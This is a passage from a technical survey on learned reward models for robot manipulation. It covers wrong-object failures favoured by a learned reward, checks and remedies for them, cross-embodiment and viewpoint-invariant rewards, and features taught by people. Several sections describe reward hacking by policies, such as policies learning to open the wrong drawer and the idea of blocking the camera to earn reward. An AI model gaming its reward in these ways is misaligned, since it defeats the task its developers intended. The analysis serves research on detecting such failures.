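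To predict the changes more exactly, Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 initial attempts with the full exponential formula, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over the eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. In the second layout, they also trained on a success classifier fitted to simulator labels. There the formula predicted a 33.3-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 15.9, so its predictions are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

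Under this rule, the problem also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a better policy succeeds in 80% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 10% and fails plainly in 10%, and the mean score for each outcome stays the same. The overall mean is then 0.59, so wrong-object failures, which average 0.61, have almost no advantage left.

A policy can also fail often but have few plain failures. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, in scenes with several similar objects, and found that in most failures the robot lifted the wrong object. With few plain failures to lower the mean, training would favor the right object only if the reward model scored it higher than the wrong one. If the reward model could not distinguish the two, training would do little to change the policy.

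### When success falls

With stronger optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average scores. Luo and colleagues studied this using a simpler kind of training. A diffusion policy's movements depend partly on its starting noise, so they froze the network, prepared 24 fixed noise sequences, and trained only the probability of choosing each one. Optimization can then concentrate on a few high-scoring sequences. For the drawer task, this setup nearly meets the conditions under which the exponential formula is exact.

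In two drawer runs with the GRPO algorithm, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Robometer's mean score more than doubled in both runs. The noise sequences could produce good behavior, since selectors trained on the simulator's reward reached 54 and 58 successes. But the sequences that Robometer scored highest usually made the arm open the wrong drawer.

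Luo and colleagues trained 20 selectors this way, on both tasks and with two reward models, and 11 of them produced more wrong-object failures. Where they could apply the formula, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The predictions were not forecasts, because the team set β from the reward gain after training and estimated the scores from attempts collected during training. For drawer selectors trained on Robometer, the first-order rule predicted the changes much better than A_W did, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.10, but there were only five such selectors.

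### Predictions for three cube placements

The stacking experiments are a better test because Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions before training. The starting policy usually chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it mostly kept reaching for the same place and so stacked the other cube. Since stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target, the scores of these two outcomes should be compared with each other, not with the mean score of all attempts.

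Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second position. With a near-red decoy, the cube's starting position affected the score more than which cube the robot stacked. The table gives the mean scores before training and the share of attempts that ended with the decoy on the block.

| Placement | Score, decoy stacked | Score, target stacked | Score, all attempts | Predicted rise? | Decoy stacked, before and after |
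|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. Swapping the cubes was enough to make the reward train the arm to do the right task instead of the wrong one, and success rose to 88% and 84% in the two harmless placements. The control reward eliminated decoy stacks in the first placement, so the task itself did not cause the failure there.

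When training included both decoys, the near-red decoy was still in the position Robometer favored. But the policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, and stacks of the blue decoy scored only 0.17. The attempts with the blue decoy therefore pushed the policy toward choosing the target's position with either decoy.

Stacking the decoy scored above the mean of all attempts in all three placements. The comparison that worked for the drawers would therefore have predicted a rise each time, but a rise occurred in only one placement. To apply the rule correctly, developers have to know which behaviors the policy trades off against each other, and finding that out here required a separate analysis of the starting policy.

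### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that developers can run before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

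The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. On a real robot, people can label the attempts from video. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the starting policy's hardware trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would also have rejected Robometer on real footage.

The check was right in all nine of their studies with full training, and in seven of these they made the prediction beforehand. However, it does not show how large the increase will be. With the published recipe, wrong-object failures scored only 0.07 above the mean and rose by 11.1 points, but in the second layout they scored 0.36 above the mean and rose by 3.8 points.

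Nine correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the studies cover only two tasks, eight of the studies use Robometer in some form, and most have three training runs per reward. No independent replication or published reply seems to exist yet. Liang and colleagues mention the result in one sentence of their survey but did not repeat the experiment.

A more basic limit is that someone has to name the failure in step 2. If nobody had thought to look at the upper drawer, wrong-object failures would have counted as ordinary ones. The mean score of all failures was about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32, so the reward would have passed the check. Watching videos of the highest-scoring attempts could reveal a category that nobody had listed. In the second layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. But neither the check nor the videos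 would reveal behavior that appears only during training, like the spinning arm that Tien and colleagues described.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check rejects a reward, training more gently is not enough. In the second layout, wrong-object failures rose slightly within the first ten rounds and kept rising at every later measurement. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under "open the middle drawer", but this made the ranking worse because successful attempts had scored higher when the instruction named the wrong drawer. The success classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but it needed 384 labeled attempts. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score brought no further benefit.

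Their other remedy needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, so opening it earns nothing.

This re-rendered reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19 and hardly changed the score of successes. Training with it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's reward. Decoy stacks disappeared in the stacking placement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the three policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

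Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from restoring the objects. A simpler remedy was to give no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This was too strict, because the starting policy nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The re-rendered reward requires a simulator that stores the position of every object, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. With that much information, developers can often program the success condition directly, as Luo and colleagues did for their control. The method is most useful when success is hard to define but the relevant objects are easy to list. It doesn't correct a reward model that accepts the right object in the wrong place. Restoring the other objects also hides accidents. If the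 robot knocked over a glass while opening the drawer, the new frames would show the glass upright, and the robot wouldn't lose any reward.

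## Rewards learned from other bodies and other camera angles

Robometer's scores hardly depended on which drawer the arm opened, although they should have. A reward learned from videos of someone else can have the opposite problem and depend on things that should not matter. Filming a person doing a task is much easier than steering a robot through it, so researchers would like to learn rewards from such videos. But a video of a person washing a dish shows a hand, a working speed and a camera angle as well as the clean dish. If every successful video ends with a hand next to a clean dish, a reward for the hand fits the videos as well as a reward for the dish. Under the reward for the hand, a robot with a metal gripper would score badly even if it cleaned the dish.

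Different bodies, which researchers call embodiments, often need different strategies for the same task. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person can scoop up all five at once, while a robot with two fingers may have to move them one by one. Videos of the two have few movements in common, so XIRL looks for a measure of progress that applies to both.

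### Matching a fast video to a slow one

XIRL trains a network φ that turns each video frame into a list of numbers, its embedding. Nobody has to label the frames or say which body appears in them. Training relies on temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), a method for aligning videos that compares two at a time:

1. Pick frame t of one video, with embedding uₜ.
2. Compare it with the embeddings vₖ of all frames in the other video, and compute the weighted average ṽ = Σ αₖvₖ, where αₖ is proportional to exp(−‖uₜ − vₖ‖²). Close frames get far more weight than distant ones, so ṽ is a soft version of the nearest neighbor.
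3. Compare ṽ with all frames of the first video in the same way, which gives each frame k a weight βₖ.
4. Compute the expected frame number μ = Σ βₖk. The loss is (μ − t)².

The loss is zero if the path leads back to the frame where it started. Suppose a fast robot washes a dish in three frames and a slow one does it in five. The table shows three embeddings that φ could learn, with one number per frame, and the average loss for paths that start in each video.

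| What φ records | Fast video | Slow video | Loss, from fast | Loss, from slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Elapsed time | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Body | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

If φ records progress, every path returns to its start. The slow video has a quarter-clean dish at 2. The fast video has no exact match, but 2 is halfway between its frames at 0 and 4, so the weighted average is also 2. If φ records elapsed time, the last two frames of the slow video both match the last frame of the fast one and return to the wrong place. If both robots took equally long, recording elapsed time would produce no loss. Videos at different speeds are therefore useful training data, because they separate progress from elapsed time.

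TCC penalizes an embedding that records only the body, but it doesn't remove information about the body from an embedding that also records progress. Suppose φ outputs two numbers, progress and a body code that is 0 for the fast robot and 5 for the slow one. The code adds 25 to every squared distance between a frame of one video and a frame of the other. This constant cancels when TCC scales the weights to sum to one, so the loss is the same as for progress alone.

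To turn φ into a reward, XIRL averages the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations. This average g represents the goal, and the reward in state s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ,

where κ is a scaling constant. With a goal at 8 and κ = 64, the slow robot's five frames score −1, −0.56, −0.25, −0.06 and 0. A leftover body code lowers the reward by the same amount in every frame, which does no harm in an attempt of fixed length, provided the robot always looks the same to the camera. A robot that could raise its score by moving out of the picture might learn to do that.

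XIRL gives this reward at every step, so the robot gets the most reward by reaching the goal and staying there. That works if a finished task stays finished. If someone replaces each clean dish with a dirty one, the slow robot averages −0.38 per step by washing dish after dish, but it can get −0.06 by leaving one dish almost clean forever. Marklund and colleagues described this as the stepping-stone failure.

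### What happens with a new body

To test XIRL, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes three objects into a goal zone. The agent has one of four bodies, either a stick in one of three lengths or a round gripper with two arms. The longest stick can sweep up all the objects at once and took 48 steps on average in the demonstrations. The gripper often moved them one at a time and took 111.

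For each body, they trained φ on 1,000 successful demonstrations from each of the other three, then trained a policy for the new body on the resulting reward. The policies learned faster with XIRL's reward than with three other learned rewards. One was a classifier that distinguishes final frames from earlier ones. Another, LIFS, pairs up frames assuming that all bodies work at the same speed, which is false here. XIRL matched or beat the simulator's reward, which counts the objects in the zone and so gives an agent no credit for approaching them.

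Zakka and colleagues also recorded people moving five pens into one cup and then another, using a bare hand, kitchen tongs, a lobster costume and other tools. The average time ranged from 11 to 38 seconds. In one test video, a hand that left the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of a hand that finished. That score is sensible, but they did not train a robot on this reward.

XIRL assumes that the videos share a set of states and that every demonstration succeeds. Suppose one in five dish-washing videos stops when the dish is half clean, so that its last frame is at 4 in the embedding instead of 8. The average goal is then 7.2, so a robot gets more reward for a slightly dirty dish than for a clean one. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) does not assume that every demonstration succeeds,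 and uses human feedback to shape the embedding. Robometer also learns from failed attempts and preferences, on a much larger scale.

### Replacing the picture with object positions

In X-MAGICAL, the body changed between training and test, but the objects looked the same. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) changed the objects too in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*. They learned a reward from the original simulation, then used it to train a new body where the objects varied in color, shape and size. With XIRL's reward, the gripper succeeded in 35% of attempts and the long stick in 56%, even though XIRL's training randomly alters the colors of its frames. XIRL's reward depended on the objects' appearance, which a test that changed only the body could not have revealed.

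GraphIRL replaces each frame with the positions of the objects in it. A detector draws a box around each object, including the hand or gripper. The network receives the corners of each box and the distances between the boxes' centers, and combines information from every pair of objects. Training then uses TCC, and the reward is again the distance to an average goal. With this reward, the gripper succeeded in 58% of attempts and the long stick in 99%. When the objects' appearance did not change, GraphIRL and XIRL did about equally well.

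Kumar and colleagues also learned rewards from videos of people, trained policies on them in simulation, and moved the policies to a real robot arm. The table gives the number of successes in 15 trials.

| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Push a cube to a target | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Put a peg in a box | 1 | 8 | 9 |

GraphIRL came close to the hand-written reward, and its lead in pushing is only two trials. But the comparison with XIRL gave GraphIRL an advantage, because the simulator supplied the exact object positions for its boxes while the policies trained, whereas XIRL worked from images of a scene unlike its training videos. A detector that lost track of an object would have made GraphIRL's reward worse. *Learn what matters* (2022) also reports that its method beat XIRL for every pair of bodies tested, in a comparison that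 used the simulator's state instead of images.

GraphIRL's boxes leave out color and texture, so GraphIRL, like FLORA, can't tell a dirty dish from a clean one. The boxes also don't show whether a gripper is holding an object or only touching it. Their corners are positions in a two-dimensional image, unlike FLORA's three-dimensional positions, so they change when the camera moves. Any invariance to viewpoint therefore has to come from the training videos.

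### Asking whether two videos show the same task

In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) train a classifier to estimate the probability that two videos show the same task, instead of measuring progress. The classifier, called the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), learns from a small set of robot recordings and a large public collection of clips of people performing everyday actions. A person closing a door and a robot closing a cabinet count as the same task, while closing and pushing count as different tasks.

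To give the robot a task, someone shows it one video of a person doing the task. The robot considers many possible sequences of actions, and a separate model predicts a video of each. DVD then scores how likely each predicted video is to show the same task as the person's video, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

A test on a real arm used robot demonstrations recorded with a file cabinet, then replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. The arm had to close the kitchen door, a familiar kind of task, and push a tissue box to the left, which was not among the training tasks. In each case, the robot received a human video of the task. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

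| Training videos | Close the door | Push the box left |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 | 5 |
| Robot only | 5 | 6 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 | 7 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 | 14 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 | 11 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 | 9 |

A reward trained only on robot videos did barely better than random actions. Adding human videos helped, even videos of unrelated tasks, but more were not always better. A simulated version of the second test may show why robot videos alone were not enough. With that reward, the robot closed a drawer in 67% of attempts but turned a faucet in only 1%. Chen, Nair and Finn suspect that the reward sent the arm to the same area whatever the person's video showed.

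DVD learns to ignore whatever varies among videos with the same label. This includes the body, the camera and the background, but also the object, because the labels are generic, such as "Closing Something". The training therefore discourages the classifier from using the drawer's identity, which is the information that Robometer failed to use. DVD also learns to tell tasks apart, but not to tell a finished task from a failed attempt, so it could recognize the motion of closing a drawer without detecting whether the drawer ended up shut. Its tests covered only tasks that needed no precise handling.

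### Removing the camera angle

If several cameras film the same scene at once, the task is in the same state in all their pictures, and only the view differs. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) uses this to learn an embedding that ignores the view, from videos that two people can record with smartphones. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) writes out the loss. Take a frame a, a frame p from another camera at the same moment, and a frame n from the first camera at a distant moment. With f for the embedding and a margin α, the loss is

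max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α, 0).

The loss is zero when the embeddings of the two simultaneous frames are closer together than those of the two frames from the same camera, by at least the margin. An embedding of the background or the lighting would have a high loss, because those are most alike in frames from the same camera.

This loss can also discard useful information. If one camera shows a stain on a dish and the other shows only the back, training pulls the two embeddings together, which favors features that both views share over the stain. The loss also treats any two moments far apart in time as different. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and starts again, the cup may be exactly where it was, but training pushes the embeddings of the two frames apart. Zakka and colleagues included a single-camera version among the rewards that XIRL outperformed, so their experiment did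 not test how well multiple cameras remove the effect of viewpoint.

Adversarial training removes the camera angle without needing simultaneous recordings. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, start from GAIL, whose reward comes from its discriminator. If the teacher and the student appear in different scenes, the discriminator can simply recognize the scene. They therefore split it into a feature extractor, a classifier that guesses whether the behavior is expert, and another that guesses which scene the frame comes from. The extractor minimizes

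L_expert − λL_scene,

so it learns features that help the expert classifier and confuse the scene classifier. Stadie and colleagues report success on three simple simulated tasks. In two of them, moving a point and reaching with an arm, the cameras were about 40 degrees apart. In the third, balancing a pendulum, the pole had a different color.

Removing scene information from the features works only if skill and scene do not always go together. If every recording of the teacher's scene showed an expert and every recording of the student's scene showed a novice, features with no information about the scene would contain none about skill either. Stadie and colleagues therefore add recordings of a novice in the teacher's scene. Early in training, removing scene information still conflicts somewhat with keeping information about skill, because only the teacher's scene contains skilled behavior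 and any sign of skill identifies the scene. The features may still retain signs of skill that appear only in movement, because the expert classifier receives two frames a few steps apart and the scene classifier receives only one.

### Giving the reward model the camera's position

In an image, a cube resting on another cube can look much like a cube standing behind it. Knowing where the camera is makes the image easier to interpret, so *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the camera's position instead of trying to remove the effect of the viewpoint. The model starts from Robometer and is fine-tuned separately for each task.

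Each small patch of an image corresponds to a line of sight from the camera. If c is the camera's position and d the line's direction, its moment is m = c × d, and the pair (d, m) identifies the line. Two lines meet or run parallel exactly when

d₁·m₂ + m₁·d₂ = 0.

For example, let one camera at the origin point along (1, 0, 0), and another at (2, 2, 0) point along (0, −1, 0). The moments are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −2), so the expression is 0, and the lines meet at (2, 0, 0). If the second camera is raised by 1, its moment becomes (1, 0, −2) and the expression equals 1. The lines no longer meet, so the two patches can't show the same point.

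AnyviewMeter adds each line's direction and moment to the features of its patch. With two cameras, it also uses the directions and moments to relate patches to each other. It processes simultaneous frames from both cameras together instead of scoring each camera's video separately and averaging the scores. The table gives the average error in predicted progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four simulated tasks. In each task, one camera was in a fixed position and the other was at an angle far to the side.

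| Task | Original Robometer, averaged | Fine-tuned on images, averaged | AnyviewMeter, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.190 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.234 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.293 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.149 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Across all camera positions, the joint model had 41% to 69% less error than averaging the fine-tuned scores. On real robots with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, it had about 21% less. These comparisons combine the effects of camera geometry and joint processing. With a single camera, where only geometry could help, the error in picking up a cube fell by about 21% when the field of view changed.

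AnyviewMeter needs calibrated cameras and labeled recordings of each task. In the simulated experiments, the labels came from the simulator's state. The results cover its progress predictions, not policies trained on them. Tu and colleagues point out that geometry cannot recover what an obstacle hides, so a second camera is needed when a robot arm blocks the view of a stack.

### When the camera misses the decisive moment

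Blocked views are common. In RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues' benchmark of real robot videos, more than a third of the single-camera views give only partial or insufficient evidence of whether the robot did the task. The researchers compared these views with sufficient views of the same moments, so only the camera differed. The table gives Macro-F1, which averages how well an evaluator detects gains and losses of progress.

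| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.588 | 0.561 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| LRM-8B | 0.158 | 0.215 |

Reduced views lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 single-camera evaluators. The exceptions are SOLE-R1, whose score hardly changed, and LRM-8B, which did badly with either view.

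Some views contained no evidence about the task. Most evaluators that compared two frames at a time still reported progress from these views, almost as often as a rule that always predicts a rise. General VLMs that received the whole video kept their scores nearly constant. This is reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the hidden state of the task did change. None of the evaluators could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. ProgressLM, a model in the survey but not in this test, can label a question unanswerable, but it does so when a video doesn't match its reference demonstration, not when the camera doesn't capture the outcome.

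A perfectly view-invariant reward would give the same score from every angle. This is desirable when the camera shows the outcome, but when the outcome is hidden, a confident score is a guess. If the guess is usually "progress", a policy could earn reward by blocking the camera, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The benchmark did not test for this.

Extra cameras helped when the evaluator had a separate input for each camera. Five such evaluators did better with a reduced view plus two other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views side by side in one image, did not benefit from the extra cameras.

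However, these evaluators treat one camera as primary, and the choice of camera affects their judgments. When Liang and colleagues swapped the primary camera, the predicted direction of progress changed more often than when they reran the same input, so random variation alone does not explain the difference. AnyviewMeter may have a similar weakness because it takes its final score from the last camera in the sequence. Tu and colleagues also say their design does not guarantee the same result if the cameras are in a different order. Liang and colleagues suggest that a multi-camera evaluator should have to beat a simple vote among single-camera scores, whichever camera comes first.

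## People teaching the features a reward should use

GraphIRL's designers chose to make its reward depend on object positions, and AnyviewMeter's designers chose to make it account for the camera's position. The people who use a robot can make such choices too, and they may care about things no designer thought of. Tien and colleagues had to program the feature that marked a successful scratch, but other researchers have tried to let people who can't program teach features by moving the robot, comparing its movements or explaining what they want.

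Researchers ask people about features directly because a demonstration has to convey both which features matter and how to trade them off. Someone who steers a cup around a laptop may want to avoid the laptop, keep the cup level or just make a curved movement, and a single demonstration doesn't show which.

### How a robot notices a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) starts with a robot arm carrying a cup across a table. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features it already has, such as the cup's height and tilt. The planned route passes over a laptop, so a person pushes the arm aside, but neither height nor tilt explains this push.

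Their method, FERL, first estimates how well the known features explain the correction. Let a be the push and a* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the work, give the robot's confidence in its features as

β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²).

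Suppose that pushing down changes only the cup's height, and that pushing sideways changes neither height nor tilt. A downward push of strength 5 is the smallest push with that effect, so the denominator is zero and the confidence is as high as it can be. A sideways push of strength 5 leaves the known features the same as they would have been with no push, so the denominator is 25 and the confidence is low.

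If the confidence is below a threshold, the robot asks for a new feature. Otherwise it adjusts the weights of the features it has. This can go wrong when a correction also happens to change a known feature. A push of 3 downward and 4 sideways gives a denominator of 25 − 9 = 16. If that passes the threshold, the robot will infer that the person wants the cup lower, and it will never ask about the laptop.

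### Feature traces

A feature trace is a movement along which the feature steadily falls. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person puts the cup directly above it, where the feature is highest, and moves the arm sideways until the cup is far enough away. In the experiments, the feature that people had to teach was

φ(s) = max(0.3 − d, 0),

where d is the horizontal distance from the laptop in meters. The robot never receives this formula and instead trains a small neural network on the traces.

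Each trace gives many comparisons, because every state should have a higher feature value than all the later ones. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs. The network learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature values of two states in place of the total rewards of two trajectories. All traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low value, so any two traces add a tie between their starts and another between their ends. Ten traces of this length give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 ties. For the ties, FERL uses the same kind of loss as Moya and colleagues use for pairs of equally good answers. Because there are few ties, Bobu and colleagues repeated each one five times and gave it ten times the weight.

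The ties can rule out a wrong feature that fits every ordered pair. For example, a person might give two traces, one 10 cm above the laptop and one 40 cm above it. The table gives the distances from the laptop in centimeters.

| Point in the trace | Horizontal, both traces | Straight-line, low trace | Straight-line, high trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Second | 10 | 14 | 41 |
| Third | 20 | 22 | 45 |
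| End | 30 | 32 | 50 |

Horizontal distance and straight-line distance both grow steadily along both traces, so the ordered pairs can't distinguish them. The tie between the two starts can distinguish them, because the starts have the same horizontal distance but different straight-line distances. The difference matters for the task because a spill from a cup 40 cm directly above the laptop would land on the keyboard, even though that cup is farther away in a straight line than a cup at the end of the low trace.

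If both traces move to the left, however, the cup's left-right position also fits all the pairs and all the ties. The person has to add a trace that moves to the right to rule it out. Bobu and colleagues recommend traces in several directions and at several heights, and note that giving the same trace ten times is no better than giving it once.

The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push. It works out the path τ_H that the push would have produced, compares it with the planned path τ, and updates the weights:

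θ′ = θ − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)).

Φ is the sum of a feature along a path, α is the step size, and the weights act as penalties. Suppose the laptop feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, adds up to 3 along the planned path and 1 along the corrected one. With α = 2, the weight on the laptop feature rises from 0 to 4, and the robot plans a new route farther from the laptop.

### What experts and novices could teach

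An expert taught six features on a real robot arm with seven joints, using up to 20 traces for four of them and up to 40 for the two hardest. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The hardest feature penalized moving above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them. The network learned only this feature's general shape from 27 inputs, but it captured the details when given only the nine relevant ones.

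Feature networks can pick up spurious cues too. The positions of a robot arm's joints are strongly correlated with each other and with the joints' orientations. When the network received both, two of the six features got much worse, including the distance to a laptop in a new place. Bobu and colleagues trained separate networks on positions and on orientations, and kept whichever did better on traces held back from training. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time, and made the feature worse when it picked the wrong ones.

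The features helped the robot learn rewards. In three tasks where the robot had two features and lacked a third, FERL's reward was closer to the true one than that of a neural network that learned from up to ten demonstrations and had access to the same known features. This held for every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded states than the traces. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored higher under the true reward.

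Twelve people then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic prevented a study with the real robot. Each gave ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to those of untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but 12 people are too few to rule out a difference. When the robot lacked one feature, a novice's version of it still led to a better reward than expert demonstrations on the real arm.

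That advantage was no longer reliable when novices taught every feature. Bobu and colleagues had the robot start with no features and combine one, two or three that people had taught it. With features from experts, FERL beat learning from demonstrations once the reward depended on more than one feature. With features from novices, the errors in several features probably added up. The comparison put FERL at a disadvantage, since an expert gave the demonstrations on the real arm while the novices recorded their traces with a mouse. But the researchers also told participants which features to teach, which made the task easier than real use.

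Traces don't show whether a feature is good or bad, or how much it matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they are useful only with another kind of feedback, such as the push in the example.

### Asking which movements are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into features they can teach one at a time. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore ask them something easier, which is to pick the two most similar trajectories out of three. If two trajectories look different but the person calls them similar, the difference probably doesn't matter.

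Suppose trajectories A and B both keep the cup away from the laptop, one by going left and the other by going right. Trajectory C also goes left, but passes over the laptop. The person picks A and B. SIRL then trains a network φ to bring their embeddings together and push C away, with the loss

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between embeddings and α is a margin. It is the loss that time-contrastive networks use for frames from two cameras, applied twice because neither A nor B is the reference. If φ records the shape of the path, it might place A at 0, C at 1 and B at 5. With α = 1, the loss is 25 + 10 = 35. If φ records the distance from the laptop and places A and B at 4 and C at 0, the loss is zero.

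Many rewards can then use the same representation. To learn what a particular person wants, the robot asks for ordinary preferences and fits a reward on top of φ. One person may want the cup near the laptop to save space and another may want it far away, but both rewards depend on the distance between the two objects.

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL with simulated people who cared about four features, in two environments: a small grid and a robot arm whose trajectories each contained 2,037 numbers. They compared SIRL with an untrained network, representations trained on the same number of preferences, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a self-supervised method that learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input.

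With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL's representation predicted the four true features best in both environments, and rewards built on it ranked new trajectories most accurately. The VAE did about as well as the other alternatives in the grid but much worse with the arm, where reconstructing a trajectory requires encoding the position of every joint, whether or not it matters to people. But with only 100 queries for the arm, SIRL was no better than the untrained network.

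The representations trained on preferences were also often worse than the untrained one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these representations had captured features that correlated with the training preferences but did not cause them. Starting from a misleading representation then made it harder to learn a new reward than starting from an untrained one.

In a study with real people, ten participants each answered 100 similarity queries about distance to the table and to the laptop. The shared representation predicted the two features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also improved the accuracy of rewards learned from each participant's preferences (p = 0.025), including when the similarity queries came only from the other nine (p = 0.043). The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the study did not include the VAE. The experimenters had explained the two features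 beforehand, so the study doesn't show that similarity queries can find features nobody has mentioned.

Some participants had trouble choosing between a pair alike in height and a pair alike in distance from the laptop. The same difficulty arises in the kitchen with a clean dish on the rack, a clean dish in the sink and a dirty dish on the rack. A person could pair the clean dishes when thinking about hygiene, or the dishes on the rack when thinking about tidiness. The question is also useful only if the robot can show all three, and the original recordings contain no dirty dish on the rack.

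*What Matters to You?* (2023) applies a related approach to camera images. Its method, RAPL, uses people's preferences between trajectories to fine-tune an existing vision model so that the model's representation emphasizes what they care about. RAPL then computes the reward using optimal transport, which measures how far apart two sets of points are when matched as closely as possible. A follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), aims for a representation that, given three videos, agrees with the person about which are more alike. SIRL's results are a reason for caution about learning representations from preferences, although the preference-based networks in that experiment did not start from a trained vision model, as RAPL does.

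### Asking a language model what to ignore

Telling a robot what matters is often quicker than showing it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot's state is 19 numbers giving the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the table, the laptop and a person. GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the state and produces a mask m, where mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 otherwise.

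Training adds a penalty to the usual loss for inverse reinforcement learning:

L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

The sum runs over the states in the demonstrations and over all 19 numbers. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to number j. If the reward has a weight of 2 on the person's position and the mask marks that position as irrelevant, the noise changes the reward by 1 on average, and training reduces the weight.

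This penalty applies to states that appear in no demonstration. Weights of (½, ½) on cleanliness and racking fit the kitchen recordings as well as (1, 0). If the mask marks racking as irrelevant, training changes only the location of a clean dish on the rack and penalizes any resulting drop in reward. This favors (1, 0) without any new recordings. An invariance penalty such as IRM would need recordings from a second kitchen where racking was a less reliable cue.

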